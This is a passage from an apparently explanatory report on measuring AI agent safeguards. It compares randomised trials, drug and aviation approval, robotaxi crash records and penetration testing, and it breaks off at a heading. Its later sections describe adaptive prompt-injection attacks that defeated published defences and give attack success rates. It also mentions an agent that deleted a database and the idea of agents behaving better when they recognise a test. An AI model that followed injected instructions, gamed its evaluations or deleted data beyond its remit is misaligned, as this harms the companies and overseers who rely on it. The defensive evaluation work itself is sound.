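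A small reduction in the average click rate does even less against an attacker who needs only one click. Suppose training lowers the rate from 10% to 8.3%. If an attacker emails twenty employees who act independently, the chance of at least one click falls from 88% to 82%. The attacker can more than offset that drop by writing a better email.

Ho and colleagues also looked at why the training did so little. Only people who clicked saw it, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who had finished an interactive session at least once had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who had received the interactive training but never finished it. Making everyone finish might not help, however, because people weren't randomly assigned to finish. The difference may reflect the kind of person who does, a problem that also arises when comparing patients who take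 every pill with those who don't. People who finished a static page showed no such difference, which Ho and colleagues take as some evidence of real learning from the interactive version, though they leave the question open.

Without a control group, an employer that sent the vacation email first and the password email last would see clicks fall from 31% to 2% and might credit the training. Many earlier studies that reported large benefits had no true control group or used volunteers in a laboratory, who sometimes spent fifteen minutes on the material. Ho and colleagues cite two earlier randomised trials in real organisations that found no benefit. In the larger one, which covered 14,000 people over 15 months, employees who received training clicked more often than those who didn't.

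The San Diego trial has its own limits. It took place in one organisation and measured clicks, which are only a stand-in for break-ins, since some people who click would stop before entering a password. The fake emails came from a training company's library, so no attacker was adapting them to the staff. A setting error also let Microsoft's software follow some links automatically, and the researchers had to remove those clicks from the data. The US health department recommends monthly phishing exercises for medium and large healthcare organisations. Despite its limits, the trial gives those organisations a reason to spend the money on technical defences instead.

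### What changes when the subject is an agent

The employees in San Diego were mostly the same people in the eighth month as in the first, but an agent can change overnight. Suppose its developer replaces the underlying model halfway through a year-long trial of the database check. Both arms get the new model on the same day, so the comparison stays fair. But if the two models cause equal harm without the check, and the check halves losses with the old model but has no effect with the new one, the trial will show a 25% reduction, which is wrong for both. Analysing the models separately would fix this, but the researchers would need to collect about seventy harmful events for each. They could also freeze the software for a year, but the results would then apply to an agent that few people still use.

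Attacks can also cross from one arm of the trial to the other. Someone who hides instructions in a popular web page may reach agents at companies in both arms within a day. If forty losses come from that page, counting them as independent attacks will make the trial's margin of error much too narrow. Attackers may respond to the check by moving to companies that don't have it. The trial would then show a large benefit even if the total number of successful attacks stayed the same, and that benefit would disappear once every company installed the check. But if the check's developer spots the malicious page and gets it taken down, the unprotected companies benefit too, and the check looks less useful than it is.

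Vaccine researchers face a similar problem because vaccinated people protect their neighbours, so they sometimes randomise whole villages instead of individuals. A trial of agent safeguards might randomise hosting companies, putting all of a company's customers in the same group. That would reduce some of the spread, but there are far fewer hosting companies than customers to randomise, and attackers can easily move between companies.

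A randomised trial also leaves some people without the safeguard. Doctors generally consider a trial ethical only while experts are unsure which treatment is better. The control group was easy to defend in San Diego, where the evidence for training was mixed, the fake links were harmless and the group still took the annual security course. Giving an agent the power to delete customer records without a safeguard would be harder to defend. After the PocketOS incident, Railway would probably have struggled to justify withholding its extended deletion delay from a random half of its customers.

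Some designs avoid the worst of this. Every company in the trial could keep separate backups, and researchers could count the deletions that would have been permanent without them. All the companies could eventually receive the check, in a random order. The trial could also compare the check with a stronger one, so that nobody goes unprotected. That would require a much larger sample. If the first check allows 0.5 harmful tasks per 10,000 and the stronger one allows 0.4, the formula requires about 7.1 million tasks per arm.

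### Guidelines for trials that involve AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such trials, adapted mainly from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. The guidelines are based on five principles, each of which clearly applies to the database check.

Construct validity is whether the outcome measures what matters. A count of missing records would lack it, because it ignores copied ones. Internal validity is whether the treatment caused the difference. The guidelines list model updates and spillover between groups among the threats to it, and recommend fixing the model version and randomising whole groups where people influence one another. External validity concerns the people, tasks and settings to which a result applies, so a trial among software companies may reveal little about hospitals.

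The fourth principle, statistical conclusion validity, requires enough data to support the claim. For new causal claims, the guidelines replace the usual 5% significance level with 0.5% because early false positives would set a bad precedent in a young field. With 80% power, the stricter level would raise the database trial's requirement from 471,000 to about 800,000 tasks per arm. The last principle, transparency, ranges from disclosing what the researchers did to having independent teams repeat the work.

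The guidelines cover trials that randomly give or deny people access to AI and measure the effect on those people. A typical trial might test whether programmers work faster with an AI assistant, or whether novices with a chatbot get further with a dangerous biology task. The database trial instead assigns a safeguard and measures the effect on records. Much of the advice on versions, spillover and sample size still applies, but nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. The document also warns that more autonomous systems may change how people and AI interact in ways the guidelines can't anticipate.

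Randomised trials fit best where a person is part of the safeguard. Researchers could randomly assign employees to see either four or forty approval requests a day, plant the same dangerous commands among them, and count how many each group approves. This would measure how the number of requests affects people's decisions, which matters to anyone designing an approval step. Anthropic's testers became less careful as the number of prompts grew, but later prompts also came at the end of longer sessions. Random assignment could separate the effect of the number of prompts from that of session length.

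### What drug approval takes for granted

A drug approval system needs more than good trials. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. They argue that this works for drugs because of easily overlooked conditions, and that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, met few of them in 2024. An agent with a safeguard is a different product from a frontier model, and it meets some of these conditions better and others worse.

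Regulators need an identifiable product. A drug is a particular molecule, so they can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took it. An agent consists of a model, its tools, its instructions and its credentials, and Carpenter and Ezell note that further training or added software can change a model's risk. Two companies with the same database check don't have the same protection if one company's agent can read a file containing an administrator's password. A regulator would have to approve whole configurations or limit approval to something narrow, such as a check combined with a credential that doesn't permit deletion. Fixed permission rules are the easiest safeguards to define, while checks that are themselves AI models are much harder because the developer can replace the model at any time.

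The risks also have to be measurable. Drug regulators know where to look for most harms, such as in the liver, and have decades of data on how often they occur. Carpenter and Ezell worry that frontier AI could cause harms to which nobody can assign a probability, or which nobody has imagined. They point out that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Accidental data loss is much more like liver damage than an unimagined catastrophe, because a company can define, log and count it. Attacks are less predictable than accidents because attackers adapt.

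Outsiders can observe drug trials more easily than tests of software checks. Drug companies register their trials and run them in hospitals, observed by outside doctors and statisticians, so the trials are difficult to hide. A software developer can test a check privately as many times as it likes and publish the best result. If it ran twenty independent trials of a useless check at the 5% level, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one result that significantly favoured the check. The developer could easily conceal laboratory tests with planted commands, but not a trial with hundreds of customers.

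Approval also has to be enforceable. An unapproved drug is unlikely to reach many patients because insurers won't pay for it and licensed doctors are reluctant to prescribe it. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could detect the training of a frontier model from the computing power it uses. Regulators have no comparable signal when a company switches off the check on its own database. The businesses an agent has to go through, such as database hosts and payment services, may be best placed to enforce approval. A host can delay every deletion, for example, whether or not the customer has installed a check.

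### Whether regulation can create its own conditions

Carpenter and Ezell don't regard these obstacles as permanent, because drug regulation didn't begin with the right conditions either. The US drug law of 1906 let the government inspect and remove drugs only after they were on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that proposes an approval system for AI. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it also required proof of effectiveness.

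The law also helped create conditions that now seem natural. It defined investigational new drugs and required companies to register them, which made their trials visible. Statisticians and cancer researchers developed the trial methods over the same decades. European regulators began with weaker standards and moved towards the American ones, even though competition for business might have pushed standards down.

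A government could do some of this for agents by defining which configurations need approval, requiring developers to register tests in advance and collecting reports of data loss in a common format. That would help most with identifying the product and observing the tests, where much of the difficulty is administrative. It would help less with attacks, because attackers could still change their methods. It might also be slow, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe AI harms could arrive before regulators learn enough from a gradual process to prevent them.

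*Certified Safe* shows what a regulator might do in practice, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, with some features of drug approval. In aircraft certification, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on a detailed list of requirements and a test for each, rather than running a randomised trial. One requirement is that emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing.

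The proposed AI regulator would approve each of five phases before the next could begin:

1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Only models above 10²⁶ operations continue, a threshold that no model had reached when the report appeared.
2. Before training, the developer predicts the model's abilities at several points and describes its safety and security measures.
3. During training, the regulator compares the model with the predictions, and the two sides agree on the requirements and tests.
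4. After training, the developer runs the tests and the regulator repeats a sample of them, preferably without revealing which. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator specifies how the developer may use it.
5. After release, the regulator inspects the developer, collects reports of incidents and requires further tests. A significant change to the model means repeating a representative sample of the earlier ones.

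The report rates several problems as "deep", including writing a complete list of requirements, showing that a model meets each one, and stopping companies from secretly using uncertified models themselves. Security engineers face the first problem with threat models. *Certified Safe* describes similar problems in aviation, where Boeing persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems on the plane.

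As it stands, *Certified Safe* would regulate the model but not the systems that other companies build with it, so the certificate would not cover the check, the credentials or the backups. A certified model could still have deleted PocketOS's database. The aviation method would still be useful if a regulator or a cautious customer applied it to the whole system. One requirement might be that no deletion becomes permanent within 48 hours, whichever route the command takes. A tester could try each known route in an afternoon, without waiting for seventy databases to be deleted, and Railway's programming interface would have failed this test.

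## Road testing and crash records of automated vehicles

Makers of automated vehicles test a car against a list of requirements, much as aircraft makers do, and count the harm it causes in ordinary use, much as drug companies do. A driverless car is more like an AI agent than a drug is, because it runs on software that acts without supervision and that its developer keeps changing.

### Tracks, supervised miles and crash rates

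On a test track, engineers can pull a dummy child out from between parked cars to see whether the vehicle stops, and in simulation they can run thousands of variations. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

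Such tests can cover rare dangers without waiting for them to happen, but only dangers that someone thought to include. Replaying human crashes also leaves out mistakes that humans seldom make. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) mentions driverless cars that drove into flood water or through an active crime scene.

Supervised road testing exposes cars to some conditions that track testing leaves out. A trained driver takes over when something looks wrong, and engineers then work out what the car would have done alone. Google's cars covered about 1.3 million miles this way between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes. The record depends on those reconstructions because the driver prevents the failures that would have been the clearest evidence. A log of AI agent commands that an employee approved has the same weakness.

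Once cars drive without a human at the wheel, researchers can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. UN rules of June 2026 call for simulation, track tests, real-world trials and continued monitoring, and set a competent human driver as the minimum standard, according to UN News (2026). Drafts of the rules relied less on pass/fail tests than on monitoring and a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting.

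### How many miles are enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet with the same rate would cover n miles without a death with probability (1 − 0.0000000109)^n. Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives

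n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years if there were no deaths. By the same method, a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two about 580 million.

Even then, the fleet would only have shown that it was no worse than human drivers. If its death rate were actually 20% lower than theirs, it would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and recommended adding other methods, including simulation and pilot studies.

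They also warned that the human benchmark changes over time. The US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and it had fallen enough by 2013 that a car still matching the 1994 rate would have been much less safe than human drivers.

### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to RAND's 275 million, but the record includes deaths. Zipper reports that Waymo cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, though the cars were not directly responsible for either.

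Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. Its cars had about 3, or 95% fewer. By the same method, crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common. The table breaks these down for five of Waymo's eleven crash types.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
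| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study using about 50 million earlier Waymo miles, separated these crashes by whether the car struck another vehicle or was struck. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

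### Disputes over the human benchmark

Human drivers don't report every crash, while driverless car companies have had to report even scrapes. The US road safety regulator estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises its human benchmark for injuries to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% below it, rather than 82%.

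Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the companies' reports. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. After they excluded cases such as crashes on private property, 736 remained, of which 22% might have led to a police report. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these potentially reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the cars.

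Geography makes a bigger difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. The under-reporting adjustment explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from the areas covered, because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. The choice of benchmark greatly affects the result. Measured against the lower benchmark, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is a reduction of 47% instead of 90%, though this comparison is too harsh on Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never report.

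Another objection is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. This can't explain the whole benefit, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%. Some researchers Zipper interviewed also question the role of Waymo's remote staff, who assist cars in difficult situations. The crash rate reflects the performance of the cars and staff together, just as an agent's record with a human approver reflects both.

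There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on the streets where they operate, since two quite different methods agree, but the evidence on deaths is weak. Waymo's two fatal crashes in 127 million miles are compatible with anything from less than a sixth of the average American rate to more than four times it. One researcher in Zipper's article divided miles by deaths and found that Waymo did worse than the average American driver, who covers about 80 million miles per death. Besides relying on so few crashes, this calculation compares unlike things. When two cars collide and one person dies, both cars have had a fatal crash, but the national figure counts one death over the miles of all cars. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

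Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for other companies, because US rules require them to report crashes but not miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies. This comparison does not measure rates, so a company would look the same if its crashes of every type doubled. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles, but notes that the incidents come from several places and the miles only from California.

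### What would count as a mile for an agent

This problem is harder for agent developers because they have no agreed unit of exposure by which to divide the number of accidents. Miles are easy to count, and both human drivers and driverless cars travel them. Some miles are more dangerous than others, and Waymo's injury benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but the company can correct for this by weighting the benchmark by location.

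Tasks differ far more than miles of driving do. Correcting one address in a customer database can spoil one record, while merging duplicates can spoil all of them. A rate per task would therefore depend mainly on the mix of tasks, and a developer could improve it by adding thousands of trivial ones. A rate per command would be even more misleading. If two agents each ruin one job in a thousand, but one needs fifty commands per job and the other five, the first would look ten times safer. A rate per hour would make slow agents look safer in the same way.

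A better unit might be a task in which the agent can change or disclose live data, with a separate rate for each level of worst possible loss. One category could cover single records, a second whole tables with a tested backup, and a third whole tables without one. Developers would have to classify tasks consistently, which may be difficult, since Sufi's review of tool ratings matched the original labels only about half the time.

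There is also no agreed human baseline for destructive errors. Police records miss a third of injury crashes, but no comparable record exists for administrators who delete the wrong table and quietly restore it. A company could give employees and agents the same practice tasks, although people may take more care when they know they are being watched. The company may not need a human baseline to test a safeguard, because it can compare the same agent with and without the check, but it does need one to decide whether the agent should have the job.

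Total harm can rise even when the rate of harm falls. Zipper expects self-driving cars to lead to more driving, which would create more opportunities for crashes. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told him that "civilized countries" look at road deaths per person instead of per mile. If a safeguard halves the data lost per task but a company then gives its agents ten times as many tasks, the company will lose five times as much data.

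### When the software changes

Waymo pools miles from all its software versions. Koopman objects in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that such calculations assume an update never introduces a new defect. He told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates.

A bad update can go unnoticed for some time in a large record. Suppose a new version doubles Waymo's injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. After 15 million miles with the new version, the pooled rate would have risen by only about 5%. The new miles alone would show the problem much sooner, with about 20 injury crashes instead of the expected 10. But 15 million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above 20 per 100 million miles, roughly 18 times the human rate in RAND's calculation.

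Waymo replies that splitting the data reduces statistical power and that it evaluates each new version separately before release. Waymo (2026) also notes that its results stayed consistent as the service expanded to airports and Atlanta. This is some evidence that the typical update does no great harm, though the next one could be an exception.

In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall because its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. Streetsblog NYC (2026), a news site that campaigns for safer streets, reports that the cars kept doing this after a software update. A car that passes a school bus usually hits nobody, so the fault would barely show in a crash rate. Later that month, many Waymo cars stopped in the road during a power cut in San Francisco. Cars with the same software can fail together, so their miles are less independent than the usual margins of error assume.

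Agents have both problems, because thousands of companies may use the same model and its developer can replace it at any time. A company could treat the old model's record as a reason to expect good results from the new one, but it should restart the accident count with each new model and limit the agent's permissions until the new model has performed enough tasks.

### A car built to pass its test

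Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a manufacturer can cheat on a test when it knows the procedure in advance. US regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where cars ran on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

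Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed cars to emit less in tests than on the road. The developer of an agent safeguard could get a similar result without deception, by adjusting a check until it blocked every command on a published list. An agent that recognises tests could also behave better in them, even if nobody designed it to. In each case, measurements from ordinary work could expose the problem, as road measurements did with the cars.

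Crash records come from ordinary use, but they depend on honest reporting. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash. Agent developers who hold the only logs of their agents' accidents would have the same opportunity to misreport them.

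### Accident rates for agents

A developer could still use the basic method to measure accident rates, provided it states the operating domain, meaning the conditions to which the rate applies. Waymo's figures, for example, cover surface streets, not freeways, in cities with little snow. A developer might report that, in 4 million tasks on customer databases with daily backups, agents using a particular model and version of the database check permanently lost or disclosed records 12 times. That is 3 incidents per million tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 5.2. A hospital without backups would know that this rate didn't apply to it.

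No such rate can show how the agent would fare under attack. Kalra and Paddock list crashes caused by cyberattacks as a possible new risk of automated vehicles, and separate UN rules cover vehicle cybersecurity. Waymo's 271.3 million miles may include no serious attempt to take control of a car, and someone who found a way to take control might be able to affect the whole fleet at once. The agent's 4 million ordinary tasks may likewise include no complaint form with well-made hidden instructions. Another 4 million wouldn't help much, and the company would learn more by paying someone to write such a form.

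## Penetration tests and attacks adapted to the safeguard

A company that pays an expert to write a malicious complaint form is buying a penetration test. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains how to run one on a computer network. Most of the procedure also works for an agent and its safeguards.

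### From permission to retest

Managers first approve the test, and both sides agree in writing on its goals and on the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as guidelines and constraints set before the test begins. Without permission, the same work would be a crime in many countries. For the customer database, the rules might let the tester submit complaint forms and read the check's public documentation, forbid copying any real customer's record, and name someone to call if the system goes down.

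The two sides also choose a threat model. In NIST's outsider scenario, the tester starts with little more than the target's network addresses. In the insider scenario, the tester gets the access and information of an ordinary employee, or sometimes an administrator. An agent falls between the two, because an outsider fills in the complaint form but the agent that reads it has an employee's credentials. The company could therefore order one test in which the tester tries to influence the agent through the form, and another in which the tester takes over the agent's credentials and finds out how much damage they allow. The second test also shows how an agent could work around a restriction, though not how often it would.

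Next, the tester searches for weaknesses by listing the agent's tools, the accounts it can use and everywhere it reads text that outsiders can write. Scanning programs can compare a system with databases of known flaws. People are much slower, but NIST notes that they can find new or obscure flaws that scanners miss.

A scanner reports possible flaws, and a penetration tester confirms them by exploiting them. In most tests, the tester looks for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw. A complaint form that makes the agent open the wrong file may be harmless on its own, and so may a file containing an administrator's old password, but the company could lose its database to an attacker who combines them. Each successful exploit can also reveal something new about the system, so the tester then searches for more flaws.

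Irreversible actions are hard to demonstrate safely. A successful deletion, for example, destroys data. NIST suggests that testers can stop before the step that would cause damage. The company could also plant a dummy table for the tester to delete, or run the test on a copy of the whole system. The copy is safest, but it may lack a weakness of the real system, such as a forgotten password.

The tester's report describes each flaw, rates its risk and recommends a repair. For an agent, it should also give the model version, the number of attempts and the access the tester had, since the same finding means different things after three attempts and after three thousand. The company then makes its repairs, and the tester tests whether they work. This retest should include variations on the original attack, because if the developer has only taught the check to recognise one complaint form, a reworded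 form may still get through.

Because penetration tests are expensive and can disrupt the system, NIST says one a year may be enough for a network, with cheaper checks in between. It also calls an assessment a snapshot of security at one point in time. But an agent's model can be upgraded in much less than a year. Anthropic published its safety tests of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded model ten weeks later.

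### Red teams and boundary checks

AI developers use "red teaming" for almost any deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. In the older, narrower sense, a red team imitates a particular adversary with a goal, such as stealing a customer list, and tries any route that might work. The employees responsible for detecting intruders often don't know about the exercise, so it tests them as well as the software. A penetration test usually covers an agreed set of systems and aims to find as many serious flaws as time allows.

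Checking that a control enforces its stated boundary takes less ingenuity. If the agent's credential should not permit deletion, a tester can try each type of deletion with it and confirm that each attempt fails. But this check covers only what the developer has stated. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions worked as described in its dashboard and would have passed. A penetration tester would have looked for other ways to delete a database, and might have found the programming interface that the PocketOS agent used.

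### Twelve defences that had passed their tests

Researchers who propose a defence against prompt injection often test it on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences, whereas the original tests of most had found rates near zero.

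Some of the defences add instructions telling the model to stick to the user's task. Others train the model on examples of attacks, filter its inputs with a second model, or run a hidden test that a manipulated model should fail. The automated attacks all followed the same cycle of proposing an input, observing the result, scoring it and revising the input. More than 500 people also took part in a paid competition with 40 challenges, and the participants beat every challenge.

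The table gives results for seven of the defences, all protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a simulated office. An automated search could make up to 800 queries for each scenario. The median number of queries covers only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
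|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (hidden test) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

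PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive search got past them in most scenarios. On another model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed test would have made even a useless defence look perfect, because the model resisted the fixed attack every time with no defence at all. The adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

Automated scoring can also mislead. In one of the experiments, the attacking program learned to raise its score without carrying out a real attack. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. A company testing its database check can avoid much of this problem by seeing whether the dummy table still exists.

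Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside material, so their study doesn't show that every safeguard fails. They excluded these designs because the attacks could not have worked in most of their scenarios. They note that such designs suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. A developer could test such a safeguard with a boundary check, then look for tasks where the plan must depend on what the agent reads. An agent that handles complaints would often face such tasks, since it can't decide which record to correct until it has read the complaint.

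### Web agents in 2026

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 web pages with malicious pop-ups for *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a fake login page or granted a permission. The researchers tested 10 defence set-ups on an agent that sees only screenshots and 11 on one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields.

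With no defence, attacks using the fixed pages succeeded about 90% of the time against both agents. Most of the defences barely changed this rate, though several had cut successful attacks to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups that openly stated their malicious purpose. A defence can therefore stop nearly all the attacks on one fixed list but few on another, even when no one has adapted an attack to it.

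The best defence on the new pages, a screenshot filter called SnapGuard, reduced the attacks' success rate to 15.9% for one of the agents. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but couldn't see inside the model, and had at most ten rounds to improve each page. It raised the success rate against SnapGuard to 80.6%. Averaged over all the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against each agent.

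Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so these rates may be much too high for agents that use the strongest models. But they are good evidence about the value of the defences, since a defence that does not make a weak model any safer can hardly be called a safeguard in its own right.

### Attack rates by number of attempts

The strongest models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from its public competitions. The attacks are meant to make an agent destroy data, leak private information, compromise a system or send money. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

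| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's figures are based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so its exact rate is uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, which matters when the attacker is the user.

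These rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% at release, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September results it was 4.8%. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and its safety filters had begun routing some requests to an older model. A company relying on the first figure would have underestimated the risk from the second set of attacks by more than half.

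The attack success rate also depends on the type of task. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and zero when it used other tools. VentureBeat reports an even wider gap for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A single rate for the model would be of little use to a company whose agent does only one of these tasks.

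An attacker's chance of success rises with repeated attempts, but less than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would reach 38% after 10 and 99% after 100. This is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. The 63% figure is too pessimistic for a company in a hard scenario, while a company in an easy one may lose its data within the first few attempts.

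Gray Swan's benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, which people wrote by adapting to earlier models. Anthropic warns that such fixed sets can give a false sense of security, and it also runs adaptive tests on coding and computer use. Its September tests of browser agents used attacks generated against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so a low attack success rate might mean only that the newer models had different weaknesses. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's browser agent resisted attacks in all 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, the failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, and that bound does not apply to attackers who study Opus 5 itself.

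### The tester, the time and the access

How much a penetration test finds depends on who carries it out. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. But only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hired only one of these three would have missed at least a quarter of the scenarios that someone could break.

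The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the search ran only once on each scenario, while dozens or hundreds of people may have tried it. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have done much better. People also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. It probably makes sense to hire more than one tester and use a program as well, because together they will find more than the best of them would alone.

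Extra time helps up to a point. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped finding new successes after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and they suspect that many short parallel searches would use the remaining queries better than a single long one. A company with money for ten days of testing might learn more from five people for two days each than from one person for ten, although understanding a complicated system can take most of those two days.

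Knowing the design of a defence also helps the attacker. Against MELON, the defence with a hidden test, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on one model without any knowledge of the defence, and in 95% with full knowledge of its design. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because documents leak and products can be bought and taken apart. Testing without that knowledge can still help estimate how much protection the secrecy gives, but the company should expect to lose that protection eventually.

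An attack success rate can also be measured per attempt or per target. In one of the human challenges against MELON, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, but someone still beat the challenge, so a developer could truthfully report a success rate of 0.4% or 100%. The company with the customer database would care about the 100%, because one successful attack is enough to lose the customer list. Even as a per-attempt rate, the 0.4% is hard to interpret, since many submissions may have come from beginners or from people resending the same thing.

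### The missing false blocks

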